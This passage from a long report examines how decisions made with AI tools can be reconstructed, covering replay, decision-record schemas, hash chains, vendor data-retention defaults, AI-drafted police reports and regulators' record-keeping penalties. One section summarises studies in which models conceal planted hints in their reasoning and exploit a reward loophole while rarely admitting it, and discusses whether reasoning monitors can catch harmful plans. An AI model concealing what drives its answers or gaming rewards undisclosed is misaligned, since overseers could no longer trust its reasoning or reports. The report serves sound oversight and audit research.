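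The random draws are the least obvious item. Without them, she has only the measure that can't distinguish an idle step from a decisive one. They also help her tell the two kinds of zero apart. Mahale proposes that the software derive each draw from a key containing only the run's identifier, the step's number and the rerun's number, so that it can reproduce the draw even if the rerun has diverged. This takes no extra work at the design stage, but nobody can add it afterwards. The item on Mahale's list that takes the most resources is the full set of probabilities at each draw, which makes the estimates more precise but isn't essential.

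Some steps, such as sending a payment or a letter, shouldn't be rerun, so the record has to mark those as well.

A provider that makes its model perfectly repeatable to fix replay also removes the variation this kind of test relies on. If a step involves no chance, redoing it always gives the same result, so its measured effect is zero however important it was. The investigator can still edit the step's output, for instance by adding the parental leave to the summary, but she then has to choose the change herself.

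The officer is a bigger obstacle because Mahale's method requires a fixed, recorded rule that turns the last step into an outcome, and the officer's judgment isn't such a rule. At best, the method could explain how the summary and the score came about, but not the refusal.

No one has shown that the method works on a real system, since all these results come from an invented chain of coin tosses. Mahale planned a test on a live system to see whether the steps that monitoring tools make prominent, such as the longest-running or the wordiest, are the ones that change the outcome. The plan is public, but Mahale had no access to a live regulated system and did not run the test.

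### Whether a reasoning trace gives the real reason

It would be much easier to read the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. A stored trace is appealing for the same reason as a note the officer might have written at 14:05, because it dates from the time of the decision. Researchers can test whether the trace includes what drove the answer, usually by planting an influence and checking whether it appears there.

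Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, biased multiple-choice tests in two ways. In one, the first option was the right answer to every example in the prompt. In the other, the user suggested an answer, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. The others gave plausible arguments for the wrong option.

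The models in that study did not produce the long reasoning traces that became common later. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two that did, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. In those cases, after a correction for switches that would have happened by chance, Claude's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. Traces that left the hint out were longer on average, so a trace's length is not evidence that it discloses what influenced the answer. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models came to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the tasks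 they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Both models are well behind those of late 2026, and the rates may have changed since. A reasonable objection to the method is that a model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning, but may be unable to do a long calculation without writing it out. On this basis, Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that traces remain valuable for catching complicated harmful plans. They accept that a trace may be mere rationalisation when the task is to audit decisions for bias. The loan decision falls into this second category, because a model needs no written reasoning to leave out a letter.

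A trace is therefore more useful as evidence against the lender than in its defense. A remark in the trace that a parent of a young child is a poor risk would be very damaging, but the absence of such a remark would prove little.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, concludes that an agent's own account of the limits it respected should count as evidence only if something outside the model supports it, such as a log showing that the permission system checked the limit.

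### Competing designs for a decision record

If a model's explanations of its decisions are unreliable, the surrounding records have to supply more of the evidence. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) surveyed more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions. None covered the model, the organisation's rules, the links between systems and the human review together, so Solozobov designed a new format. The table compares it with three existing formats and with Mahale's list.

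| Design | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Open Policy Agent's decision log | The input, rule version and result when software applies a policy | The model's details; human overrides |
| PROV, a web standard for the origin of data | Which data, activity and person each item came from | Why anyone took a particular course |
| Faramesh's action record for agents | Who attempted what, under which policy version, and whether the system allowed it | The agent's reasoning, by design |
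| Solozobov's schema, in full | Inputs, versions, rules, links to other systems, overrides and their reasons | How the model turned inputs into an output |
| Mahale's specification | Ordered steps, random draws, outside data, serving software | Anything a person decided |

Solozobov's schema comes in three sizes. The smallest contains only the ten fields that every record must have: the schema's version, an identifier, the type of decision, the kind of logic behind it, the output, whether a person overrode it, the time, a sequence number, a link in a hash chain and a label for the record's size. It omits the inputs and the model's version. Such a record takes up an estimated 200 to 500 bytes, and Solozobov considers it enough for the AI Act's basic duty to record events automatically. For the scoring model in the loan case, it would preserve the score of 612 but not the figures used to calculate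 it.

A full record takes up an estimated 5 to 20 kilobytes. That is trivial for a lender, but perhaps not for a system that screens thousands of card payments a second. Solozobov expects full records to slow existing tamper-proofing tools by a factor of 10 to 50, though this estimate is extrapolated from other researchers' benchmarks and no one has measured the slowdown.

Whatever the size of the record, the applicant would have benefited from the rule that when a person makes the decision, the record must identify that person and contain a reason. The officer couldn't have closed the case without writing one. The schema's privacy default is less helpful to an investigator, because it replaces personal data with hashes, which are short codes calculated from the content. If the lender had stored a hash of the letter, the applicant could have used an identical copy to prove that the system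 had received it, but nobody could have recovered the letter's text from the hash.

### When a complete log still can't answer the legal question

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can satisfy the letter of the AI Act's Article 12 and still not support a finding of fact. To support one, the record must assign events to the categories the law uses and contain the relation between events on which the finding depends, which ordinary logs often fail to do.

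Janssen gives the example of an information barrier in a bank. One agent is allowed to read confidential files about a planned takeover, and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The log shows that the first agent read a file, that the second sent a message an hour later, and that both actions were permitted. The legal question is whether the message contained anything derived from the file. Answering this would require a record that marks the file as inside information and traces where the message's content came from. More log entries of the same kind or better protection against tampering would not provide that information.

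A log may record that a system acted but not whether anyone had the authority and time to stop it. A regulator needs both facts to determine whether human oversight was possible.

The argument is persuasive about what a log can prove by itself, but courts usually consider other evidence too. A witness can explain that a folder held takeover files, and a contract can show who had authority to intervene. Missing labels are therefore easier to supply than missing relations, since a witness is unlikely to know which source a model used for one sentence. Janssen also excludes questions of fairness and discrimination, which depend on patterns across many decisions. The criterion can help establish whether the officer's summary came from a file that included the letter, but not whether the lender treats parents worse than other applicants.

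Janssen has designed a test in which expert panels try to answer such questions from a plain log, a log that also shows where the data came from, or a log with both data origins and legal labels. The 2026 report does not give results. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion would be wrong or trivial if the panel with the plain log did as well as the others.

### Evidence scattered between agents

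The relation between two events is hardest to recover when different companies hold the records of each. Solozobov scored four kinds of system by how many of six types of evidence they produce without extra instrumentation. Fixed-rule systems produced five, systems combining rules with a model three, a conventional model with a human reviewer one, and multi-agent systems none. The scores are one researcher's judgments, and they exclude evidence that a careful firm could add. Giving half marks for evidence that takes extra work keeps the same order and still leaves multi-agent systems far behind the rest.

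The score for agents is low because a coordinating agent divides a job among others that each keep notes in their own format, with no shared identifier to link them. Many also discard their notes when the task is over. Solozobov proposes that every agent pass on an identifier and record what it was asked to do, within what limits, and what it delegated in turn. This depends on cooperation, because a lender's agent can log what it sent to another company's model and what came back, but it cannot make that company log anything.

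*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a related gap, in which every call an agent makes carries valid credentials but nobody can trace it to a task that a person approved. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity-software company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations said they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

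Digital signatures can close part of the gap. If each agent signs what it passes on, the chain shows whose key authorised each step. Surapani and colleagues stress that a signature doesn't show that the person who started the chain understood or intended the final action. For example, a manager who approves "clear the backlog of applications" has not obviously approved each refusal that follows.

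### How a hash chain exposes tampering

Most of these designs include some protection against later changes, often a hash chain. In a toy version for the loan log, the software computes a fingerprint for each entry by multiplying the previous fingerprint by three, adding the number in the new entry and keeping the last two digits. Suppose the lender later changes the score from 612 to 598 to make the refusal appear unavoidable, since its officers may not approve a loan for a score below 600.

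| Log entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score returned (later altered to 598) | 612 | 12 | 98 |
| Monthly income corrected | 3,100 | 36 | 94 |
| Refusal signed at 14:06 | 1406 | 14 | 88 |

Changing an entry in the log changes every fingerprint after it, so the final one becomes 88 instead of 14. A regulator who had received the 14 on the day of the refusal could tell that the log had been altered. But the lender could recalculate the fingerprints and present a log that looked consistent if nobody outside had a copy of the original.

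Two digits are far too few, since a score of 712 would produce the same fingerprint as 612. Real hash functions produce fingerprints so long that finding a second entry with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

Checking a chain normally means reading every entry, including those about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results the same way until one remains. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log of this kind for agents that run on a person's own computer. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 takes only 448 bytes of fingerprints. The system typically processed an action in less than 1.3 milliseconds, so speed is not a serious objection to a lender using one.

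Neither structure proves that the log is complete. If the language model had produced two summaries, the first mentioning the parental leave, and the officer's software had logged only the second, every fingerprint would still be correct. Sequence numbers would reveal a missing entry only if someone had removed it from the middle of the log. Zhang's system records only actions that pass through its own gate. An agent can't change the log, but someone with full control of the computer can stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. On a lender's own server, that person works for the lender. Sending the top fingerprint to an outsider every hour would limit later rewriting to the most recent hour.

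### From test systems to a lender's office

The replay experiments that produced exact repeats used open models on machines the researchers controlled. A lender that rents its model cannot control how the server batches requests or uses its cache. The studies of reasoning traces used planted hints, so the researchers knew in advance which influence to look for. Nobody knows this when a lender refuses a real application.

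The experiments also largely leave people out. Solozobov concedes that staff would treat the new schema's fields as routine, as they do other paperwork. An officer with forty files to finish might paste the same reason into each, and the records would pass every automatic check. Researchers can delete entries from a test log and count how many of the gaps a tool detects, but a working lender has no list of the entries its log should contain.

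## What deployed systems keep by default

An organisation that has never faced a lawsuit or an inspection mostly keeps whatever its software stores by default. Suppliers publish these default settings, which vary so much that two lenders with the same lending policy could hold very different evidence about a refused loan.

Suppose the lender in the loan case used a language model through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to enforce its usage policies, not as an archive for customers. The Responses API, one of several ways to send a request, also stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. OpenAI keeps an agent's working data until the customer deletes it. In experiments, cached calculations from earlier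 prompts made agents' replays diverge. OpenAI keeps caches of this kind for at most 24 hours, so an investigator who arrived later couldn't restore them.

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company by default doesn't store API prompts and outputs, except those of its most capable models, which it keeps for 30 days. An older Anthropic help page, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, says the company generally deletes data within 30 days. A lender that relied on the older page might ask for a 20-day-old summary that Anthropic had never stored. By contrast, transcripts of agent sessions on an employee's own computer, in Anthropic products such as Claude Code, last six years by default, and transcripts from agents that Anthropic hosts last until the customer deletes them.

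Many companies rent models through a cloud provider instead. On Amazon Bedrock, prompt and output logging is off until the customer turns it on, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Each log entry contains the time, the model's identifier, the request, the response and the identity that made the call, which is enough to answer questions one, three and four and part of question two.

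The log can still lack important information. Requests over 100 kilobytes go to a separate storage area, so an agency that logged only to Amazon's monitoring service would probably lack the text of a 300-page medical file. The log also misses calls through another of Amazon's access points, so a developer who switched the lender's software to that one would end the logging, perhaps without noticing. If the software makes every call under one shared account, the log records the software's identity, not the loan officer's.

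### Microsoft's divided record

Microsoft keeps records of its Copilot assistant in two places. According to Microsoft, one of these, the audit log, records who used Copilot and when, the model's name and version, and which files Copilot read. It identifies each prompt and response by a number but doesn't contain their text. Microsoft keeps these entries for 180 days by default.

The text of a chat goes into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search it with discovery tools. Microsoft says that closing the chat leaves the text there, while deleting the chat starts the text's removal. A retention policy overrides the employee's deletion. If the policy is 30 days and the employee deletes the chat on day ten, the text remains searchable until the 30 days are up. A legal hold suspends permanent deletion.

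If the officer had used Copilot to summarise the application, the lender might well have still had the prompt and the summary when the applicant complained a year later, but it would no longer have had the entry listing the model's version and the files. If the letter about parental leave was a separate file, that list was the best evidence of whether Copilot had read it. The 180-day default is also one to four days shorter than the EU AI Act's six-month minimum, so a company that used Copilot for a listed purpose would have to extend it.

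Sign-in records expire even sooner. Microsoft keeps the sign-in and audit logs of Entra, its identity service, for seven days on the free edition and 30 days on the paid ones. Customers can keep the logs longer by sending them to their own storage. Upgrading to a paid edition doesn't restore entries that have already expired.

These logs now matter for agents as well as people. Robinson (2026), in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny*, describes a trial feature that gives agents on employees' computers their own identities in Entra. The log can then show that an agent asked for access, whereas previously it would have listed the employee who runs the agent. This is an improvement, but as Robinson points out, the logs cover sign-ins and administrative changes, not the agent's work. An investigator could learn that the lender's agent had signed in to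 the system holding the applicant's bank data, but not what it fetched. On 3 December 2026, New York's financial regulator warned more broadly that it may not always be possible to tell a user's action from an agent's, and asked firms how they keep evidence of a consumer's authorisation.

The table shows what would remain of the evidence after a year, when the refused applicant complained, if nobody had changed the defaults.

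| Material | Default lifetime | Left after a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra sign-in and audit logs | 7 days (free) or 30 days (paid) | No |
| Microsoft Copilot audit entries | 180 days | No |
| Microsoft Copilot prompts and responses | No fixed limit | Usually, unless the employee deleted the chat |
| OpenAI abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | No |
| OpenAI agents' working data | Until the customer deletes it | If the customer left it alone |
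| Anthropic API content, most models | None | No |
| Anthropic API content, most capable models | 30 days | No |
| Anthropic Claude Code transcripts | Six years | Yes |
| AWS Bedrock prompts and outputs | None, because logging is off | No |

Most of these defaults are far shorter than the 25 months Regulation B requires of lenders, the three years the SEC requires for broker-dealers' communications, or the four years California requires of employers. Customers can still comply by keeping their own copies. A lender, for example, can copy the summary into its loan file and keep it for as long as the law requires. If nobody does this, the only records are those the defaults preserve.

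Suppliers mostly decide how long to keep data based on their own needs, and don't consider how long a refused applicant might take to complain. OpenAI keeps prompts for about as long as it takes to spot abuse, and agents' data for as long as a customer may want to resume the task.

### Zero data retention

OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero data retention only to customers they approve, and both make exceptions. Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, and its zero-retention arrangement doesn't cover its agent interface, which can still store data.

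The reasons customers give are legitimate. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* draws on work with more than 100 companies and conversations that included every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. A bank that lets another company store its data has to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Many firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, inside information or reports on drug safety. An applicant whose bank statements are in the file also has some interest in limiting storage, since any extra copy could leak.

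Under zero retention, the lender holds the only copy of the prompt and the summary, if it saved one. Nobody outside the lender can confirm that the summary it hands over is the one the model returned. This makes little practical difference to the refused applicant, because a provider on ordinary terms would have deleted its copy eleven months before she complained. Zero retention matters more when a dispute starts within days, or when the lender saved nothing itself. Federal prosecutors may now ask a company to justify choosing zero retention.

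During 2026 the providers began to need the data themselves. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule in June with the model Claude Fable 5, arguing that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the rule, though some eligible customers have a temporary exemption. In August OpenAI announced a system that would let it serve its most advanced models without retaining business customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's rule. Anthropic announced its own version of such a system in September.

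OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems are much alike. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, where automated software looks for patterns of misuse. OpenAI receives only a signal about the type and severity of the risk. Anthropic's customers can likewise keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and pay for the storage. One of them, evidently Wells Fargo, is pleased that its logs stay in "a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys".

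Under these zero-retention terms, the customer keeps the logs. This is better for reconstruction than having no copy, because a court or regulator can demand the logs from the bank. But the software examines a rolling window of recent traffic, so a bank could pass its check without keeping any logs for the full 25 months. The bank also controls the logs and the keys, so the arrangement doesn't help with question seven.

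### What investment firms report

If providers keep little, the surviving records depend largely on whether firms make their own copies, and the survey evidence on that is poor. The most relevant recent survey covers American investment advisers. *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (Almazora, 2026) reports the results but not the number of respondents. The advisers' trade association sponsored the survey with ACA Group and Yuter Compliance Consulting, two firms that sell compliance services and so gain when advisers feel unprepared.

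In the survey, 80% of firms used AI tools and 86% kept an inventory of approved tools. An inventory shows which tools staff could have used, but not whether anyone used one for a particular client. Only 48% had formal policies on human oversight of AI outputs, and 37% had procedures for testing and validating outputs before they reached clients.

The 37% is probably not as bad as it sounds, because only 10% of firms allowed client-facing or other external uses of AI, and many of the rest may have thought they had no such outputs to test. They may be wrong, because an adviser can paste an internal summary into an email. The 48% may make the industry look better than it is, because a firm can have an oversight policy without any record that anyone followed it. The most useful figure would be how many firms keep prompts and outputs, as FINRA has suggested broker-dealers do, but none of the published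 figures measures this.

The best available figure for how many organisations can trace an agent's actions to a person is still the 28% from the survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata. Strata sells identity software, which is a reason to give the figure less weight. The survey also asked whether organisations could do this in all their environments, so a firm that couldn't do so in one department would not count towards the 28%.

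Almazora also notes that some advisers keep client data and communications well beyond the SEC's five-year minimum because the material is now valuable for training AI systems. These records may happen to help an investigator, but a firm that keeps emails to train a model has no particular reason to keep the version number of the model that drafted them.

### Recordings and drafts in the consulting room

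In health care, software increasingly writes the first draft of the medical record. An AI note-taking tool records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The signed note goes into the patient's chart, but the recording, transcript and draft, which show how the note was produced, may not be kept afterward.

In a hypothetical consultation, a patient says that his chest pain comes on when he climbs stairs and never at rest, but the signed note says it comes on at rest. If the recording and the software's draft still exist, anyone can check within minutes whether the software or the doctor introduced the mistake. If only the note exists, the hospital's audit log will show who signed it and when, but the parties will be left to dispute where the mistake came from.

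The companies behind AI transcription tools often keep none of the data they process. OpenAI, for example, stores neither the audio nor the text that passes through its transcription service. A note-taking company that built on this service would hold the only copies outside the hospital, and its contract with the hospital would probably determine how long it kept them.

American privacy law isn't the reason for deleting these records quickly. Anthropic offers health-care customers a "HIPAA readiness" arrangement that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logging, and tells them they don't also need zero retention. Yet it keeps these customers' transcripts of sessions run on employees' computers for only 30 days, compared with six years for other organisations. Medicare's minimum for the medical record itself is five years. There is a sensible case for keeping fewer copies of medical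 conversations, but doing so makes errors in the signed note harder to trace.

### Draft One

Police forces use a similar tool, and its maker openly chose to discard the draft. Axon, which makes body cameras and police software, sells Draft One, which uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. The officer fills in the gaps, corrects mistakes, signs an acknowledgement and copies the text into the department's records system. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported this in July 2025 after reading Axon's manuals and documents it had obtained from police departments.

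EFF gives the example of a report in which a man "made a threatening gesture". The officer may have seen the gesture and typed those words. But Draft One works only from the audio, so if the phrase was in its draft, it was a guess. The finished report reads the same either way, and a defence lawyer trying to find out where the phrase came from has only the officer's memory to rely on.

An Axon product manager told a roundtable that the company doesn't store the draft because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. That is a fair point about the officer's own revisions, but not about the first draft, which the officer didn't write and which is the only text that could show how much he corrected. EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports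 in heated language, but on the missing draft it relies on Axon's own explanation.

The department normally still has the camera footage and the final report, and Axon's log records that an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement. An investigator could run the same audio through the software again, but might well get a different draft.

A list of default settings doesn't show whether anyone can use the evidence that survives. Three law enforcement agencies that used Draft One differed in their ability to identify the reports written with it. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for the product's name, which appeared in a disclosure on its reports. The department in Frederick, Colorado, struggled with a similar request until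 Axon, which tracked the use of Draft One internally, exported the data. The documentation for Microsoft's hidden mailbox folders and Anthropic's six-year transcripts also doesn't show whether an ordinary lender could find one applicant's summary in them.

### California's answer

California Penal Code section 13663, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. The agency must also keep an audit trail for that period, showing who used the AI and which footage went into the report. The report must name the AI program and disclose that AI wrote all or part of it, and the officer must sign it to verify the facts.

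This is stricter than the federal approach, under which a draft letter that only the caseworker saw is probably not a record. The stricter approach answers the first, third and fourth questions well, and comparing the draft with the signed report gives unusually good evidence on the fifth. A department that found hundreds of unchanged drafts would have reason to worry that officers weren't checking them, although a single unchanged draft doesn't prove that the officer failed to check it.

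The statute has gaps too. It requires the program's name but not its version. If an officer runs the software twice and uses the second result, a literal reading requires the agency to keep only the first. The statute also does not require agencies to protect the audit trail against later changes. It covers only tools that write reports from camera recordings or dictation, so it does not apply when a benefits agency in California uses a language model to draft a refusal.

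A California Assembly analysis of the bill lists a police chiefs' association and the Peace Officers Research Association of California as opponents, and the Los Angeles County Board of Supervisors among the supporters. EFF supported the bill because it would let judges and defence lawyers see who had written what. Before the bill passed, EFF argued that Draft One could not comply because Axon had designed it not to keep drafts.

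Axon appears to have changed Draft One so that departments can keep the original AI-generated text, which the product used to discard. The *Draft One User Guide* (2026) now includes a section on an "Original AI-generated draft retention report". If departments can keep this text, no technical obstacle prevented them from keeping it earlier.

Elsewhere, some authorities have refused the tools altogether. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police that they would not accept narratives produced with AI, but said they might once the products improve. San Diego's police department also banned AI-written reports, but in July 2026 it asked suppliers for information about software that helps officers write reports. *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026) reports an estimated contract value of between $500,000 and $3 million. The department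 wants officers to finish reports sooner and answer calls faster. The head of the police union opposes the idea for now, according to *Head of Cop Union Opposes AI-Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026). If the department goes ahead, it will have to keep the first drafts, whatever the supplier's default.

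## What regulators have penalised

A supplier's default settings determine which records survive, until penalties make it expensive for firms to rely on them. This happened to American banks with text messages. Their policies mostly told staff not to discuss business on apps the bank couldn't record, but staff did so anyway, and the messages stayed on their own phones. From December 2021 the SEC fined one firm after another for failing to keep these messages, and by January 2025 the penalties had passed $2 billion.

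### The messages on bankers' phones

The campaign grew out of other investigations. SEC staff had sent subpoenas and document requests to JPMorgan's brokerage arm in numerous cases, and the firm often responded without searching its employees' personal phones. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), employees often discussed securities business by text, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and the firm kept none of these messages. Senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the firm's policy did the same. JPMorgan admitted all this and acknowledged that the SEC had received some evidence late and some not at all. It paid $125 million, and the derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2021), ordered it to pay another $75 million the same day.

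The SEC announced that it had begun investigating other firms and invited them to report themselves. In September 2022 sixteen firms agreed to pay a combined $1.1 billion. The last batch of settlements came in January 2025, with penalties from $600,000 to $12 million. In its enforcement results for fiscal 2025, the SEC (2026) counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal 2022.

These cases were easy to bring because Rule 17a-4 plainly requires a broker-dealer to keep messages about its business. Most of the messages clearly qualified, though lawyers can argue about where "business as such" ends. In the *Arete* case, the judge reproduced a broker's text exchange in the opinion and readily classed messages about soliciting customers and raising funds as broker-dealer business.

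The breach was also simple to prove. A text message leaves a copy on at least two phones. Investigators could have a firm collect messages from a sample of employees and check whether its archive held them. If a message about a deal was on an employee's phone but not in the archive, the firm had broken the rule, and investigators did not have to work out whether the deal was improper.

The SEC didn't have to show that any customer had lost money, and a bank couldn't reduce its penalty by arguing that the lost messages were harmless. A bank could hardly treat a $125 million penalty as a routine cost.

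The penalties firms paid are better documented than the changes they made. JPMorgan had to hire a compliance consultant to review how it kept messages from personal devices and how it dealt with employees who broke the rules. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2023 that Morgan Stanley had passed some of the cost on to its staff, in individual penalties that reached more than $1 million. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the campaign boosted firms' compliance efforts generally. That is plausible, but more effort does not necessarily mean fewer missing messages, and nobody can count missing messages from an archive.

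### The SEC's retreat

Two SEC commissioners objected to the campaign before it ended. *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026) quotes their September 2024 dissent, in which they doubted that firms had "an achievable path to compliance". The firm in that case had been working on the problem for at least sixteen years. Paul Atkins, who became chairman in 2025, had also criticised the campaign, and the SEC had brought no similar case by March 2026.

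In April 2026 the SEC went further and called the cases a misallocation of its resources, because they had identified "no direct investor harm". The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, agrees, and its *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) complains of "vastly disproportionate penalties". The complaint about size has some merit, since a firm that had tried for years to stop its staff texting could still pay millions.

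The argument about harm is weaker. JPMorgan had admitted that its missing messages hampered investigations, some of them permanently. If the lost messages contained evidence of fraud, the SEC could not have proved the harm that it now says was absent. Requiring proof of harm before penalising missing records rewards the firms that lost the most records.

Regulators have retreated only partly. The SEC declined to reopen earlier settlements, even for firms that called their penalties disproportionate, and it kept its record-keeping claim against Arete when it could have dropped it. In January 2026, FINRA fined the broker-dealer Benjamin F. Edwards $750,000 over unrecorded messages. The duty to keep messages is therefore the same as in 2021, but the penalties for breaching it are now much smaller.

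### Whether missing AI logs would be as easy to punish

Securities firms' duty to keep records is much less clear for AI logs than it was for texts. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that, according to a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology suppliers, neither the SEC nor FINRA had set AI-specific retention requirements by July 2026. The panellists added that existing rules generally apply whether a person or a machine did the work. That is right, but it doesn't settle whether a prompt is a communication. The SEC has also withdrawn a 2023 proposal that might have required more records of firms' use of AI.

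The duty is clearer under Regulation B. Without any new AI law, a regulator could use it to penalise the lender in the loan case for discarding the summary its officer relied on. California's rule for employers is clearer still because it names the inputs and outputs of automated systems.

The harder problem is proving that a prompt is missing. A text message also exists on the other person's phone, but the only other copy of a prompt is usually the model provider's, and on common terms the provider deletes it within 30 days or never keeps one. An examiner who opened the refused applicant's file would find an application, a score and a signed letter, with no sign that a prompt was missing.

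An examiner could get round this by comparing the provider's monthly bills with the lender's archive. If the lender had paid for 4,000 summaries in March and held none of them, the bill would be enough to prove that records were missing, though it wouldn't show which applicants were affected.

A duty to file a record is easier to police than a duty to keep one, because the regulator can see when a filing doesn't arrive. In January 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the broker Infinox £99,200 for failing to submit 46,053 transaction reports, a gap the authority found through its own monitoring. These reports contain the field that identifies an algorithm behind a trade. Nobody files a comparable report when a lender refuses a loan, and filing the full contents of every application would create serious privacy problems. A short notice identifying any model used would be much less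 intrusive.

A regulator that found AI logs missing would also have to decide whether to penalise their absence without proof of harm. The case for doing so is stronger than it was for text messages. An investigator who lacks a banker's messages may still be able to examine the trades and emails and question the person the banker was messaging. But without the summary, the refused applicant may have no other evidence that the lender's software ignored her letter.

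### Hospitals and their access logs

In health care, regulators have penalised organisations over their handling of logs. The Office for Civil Rights, the part of the US health department that enforces HIPAA, can act when a hospital doesn't record activity in its systems, or records it but never reviews the records. The cases in the table also involved other failings, such as poor access control, so the penalties weren't for the logging failures alone.

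| Organisation | Year and amount | Fault with the logs | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorial Healthcare System, Florida | 2017, $5.5 million | Nobody regularly reviewed them | The hospital group reported misuse by staff |
| Texas Health and Human Services Commission | 2019, $1.6 million | Too little recorded to show who had seen the data | The agency reported that patient data was visible online |
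| Montefiore Medical Center, New York | 2024, $4.75 million | Inadequate recording and monitoring | Police told the hospital that someone had stolen a patient's data |
| BayCare Health System, Florida | 2025, $800,000 | Nobody regularly reviewed them | A stranger sent a patient images of her own chart |

At Memorial, someone used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office every day for a year, which exposed the records of 80,000 people. Memorial's own risk assessments had warned about unreviewed logs since 2007, and reviewing the log could have revealed the misuse.

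The Texas case is the closest precedent for missing AI records. A software flaw let people view the details of 6,617 patients online without logging in. The agency couldn't work out how many unauthorised people had looked because the system recorded too little. The Office for Civil Rights treated the inadequate audit controls as a violation in their own right.

None of these four cases penalised a hospital for being unable to explain what its sepsis model did. All of them began with a leak of patient data. Under these precedents, a hospital that logged every user but nothing about the model's scores would face little risk of a penalty. Enforcement is also slow, and Montefiore's settlement came eleven years after the 2013 theft.

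A court ruling also makes the logging rule harder to enforce. In 2021 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi threw out a $4.3 million penalty against the MD Anderson cancer centre, which had lost unencrypted devices. HIPAA required "a mechanism" for encryption, and the court held that the hospital had one even though staff hadn't used it on every device. The logging rule also requires "mechanisms", so a hospital that recorded some activity but not the model's could make the same argument, with a decent chance of success in those three states.

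### Who can penalise an agency

The Texas penalty is unusual because one level of government fined another for inadequate records. The National Archives has no such power over federal agencies. If an agency unlawfully destroys records, its head must tell the Archives and ask the Attorney General to help recover what can be recovered. If the head does nothing, the Archives must make the request itself and inform Congress. An official who wilfully destroys records can go to prison for up to three years, but that offence doesn't cover someone who let a chat expire without thinking about it.

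In July 2022 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general told Congress that the Secret Service, while replacing its phones, had erased text messages from 5 and 6 January 2021, around the attack on the Capitol. The National Archives gave the Secret Service 30 days to report on what had happened, but had no power to fine it.

In Britain, an official who destroys or conceals requested information to prevent its release commits a crime under the Freedom of Information Act. The first known conviction came in March 2020, fifteen years after the offence took effect. A resident had asked Whitchurch Town Council in Shropshire for the recording of a meeting. The town clerk deleted it, then told him that the council had already erased it under its normal policy. The court fined her £400 and ordered her to pay £1,493 in costs.

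The excuse that the clerk gave falsely would often be true of AI records. If a platform deletes a caseworker's chats after 30 days and nobody requests them until the second month, there is no offence, because nobody destroyed them to defeat a request. Even deliberate deletion is hard to prosecute, because the case must normally begin within six months and the requester may not learn of the deletion by then.

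Some American states let the person who requested a record collect the penalty instead. In Washington, a court may award a requester up to $100 for each day an agency wrongly withheld a record. This gives requesters outside government a reason to pursue the agency. But it works best when the record exists and the agency is refusing to release it. Also, a claimant who doesn't know that a model summarised her file won't ask for the summary.

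### No penalty yet for missing AI records

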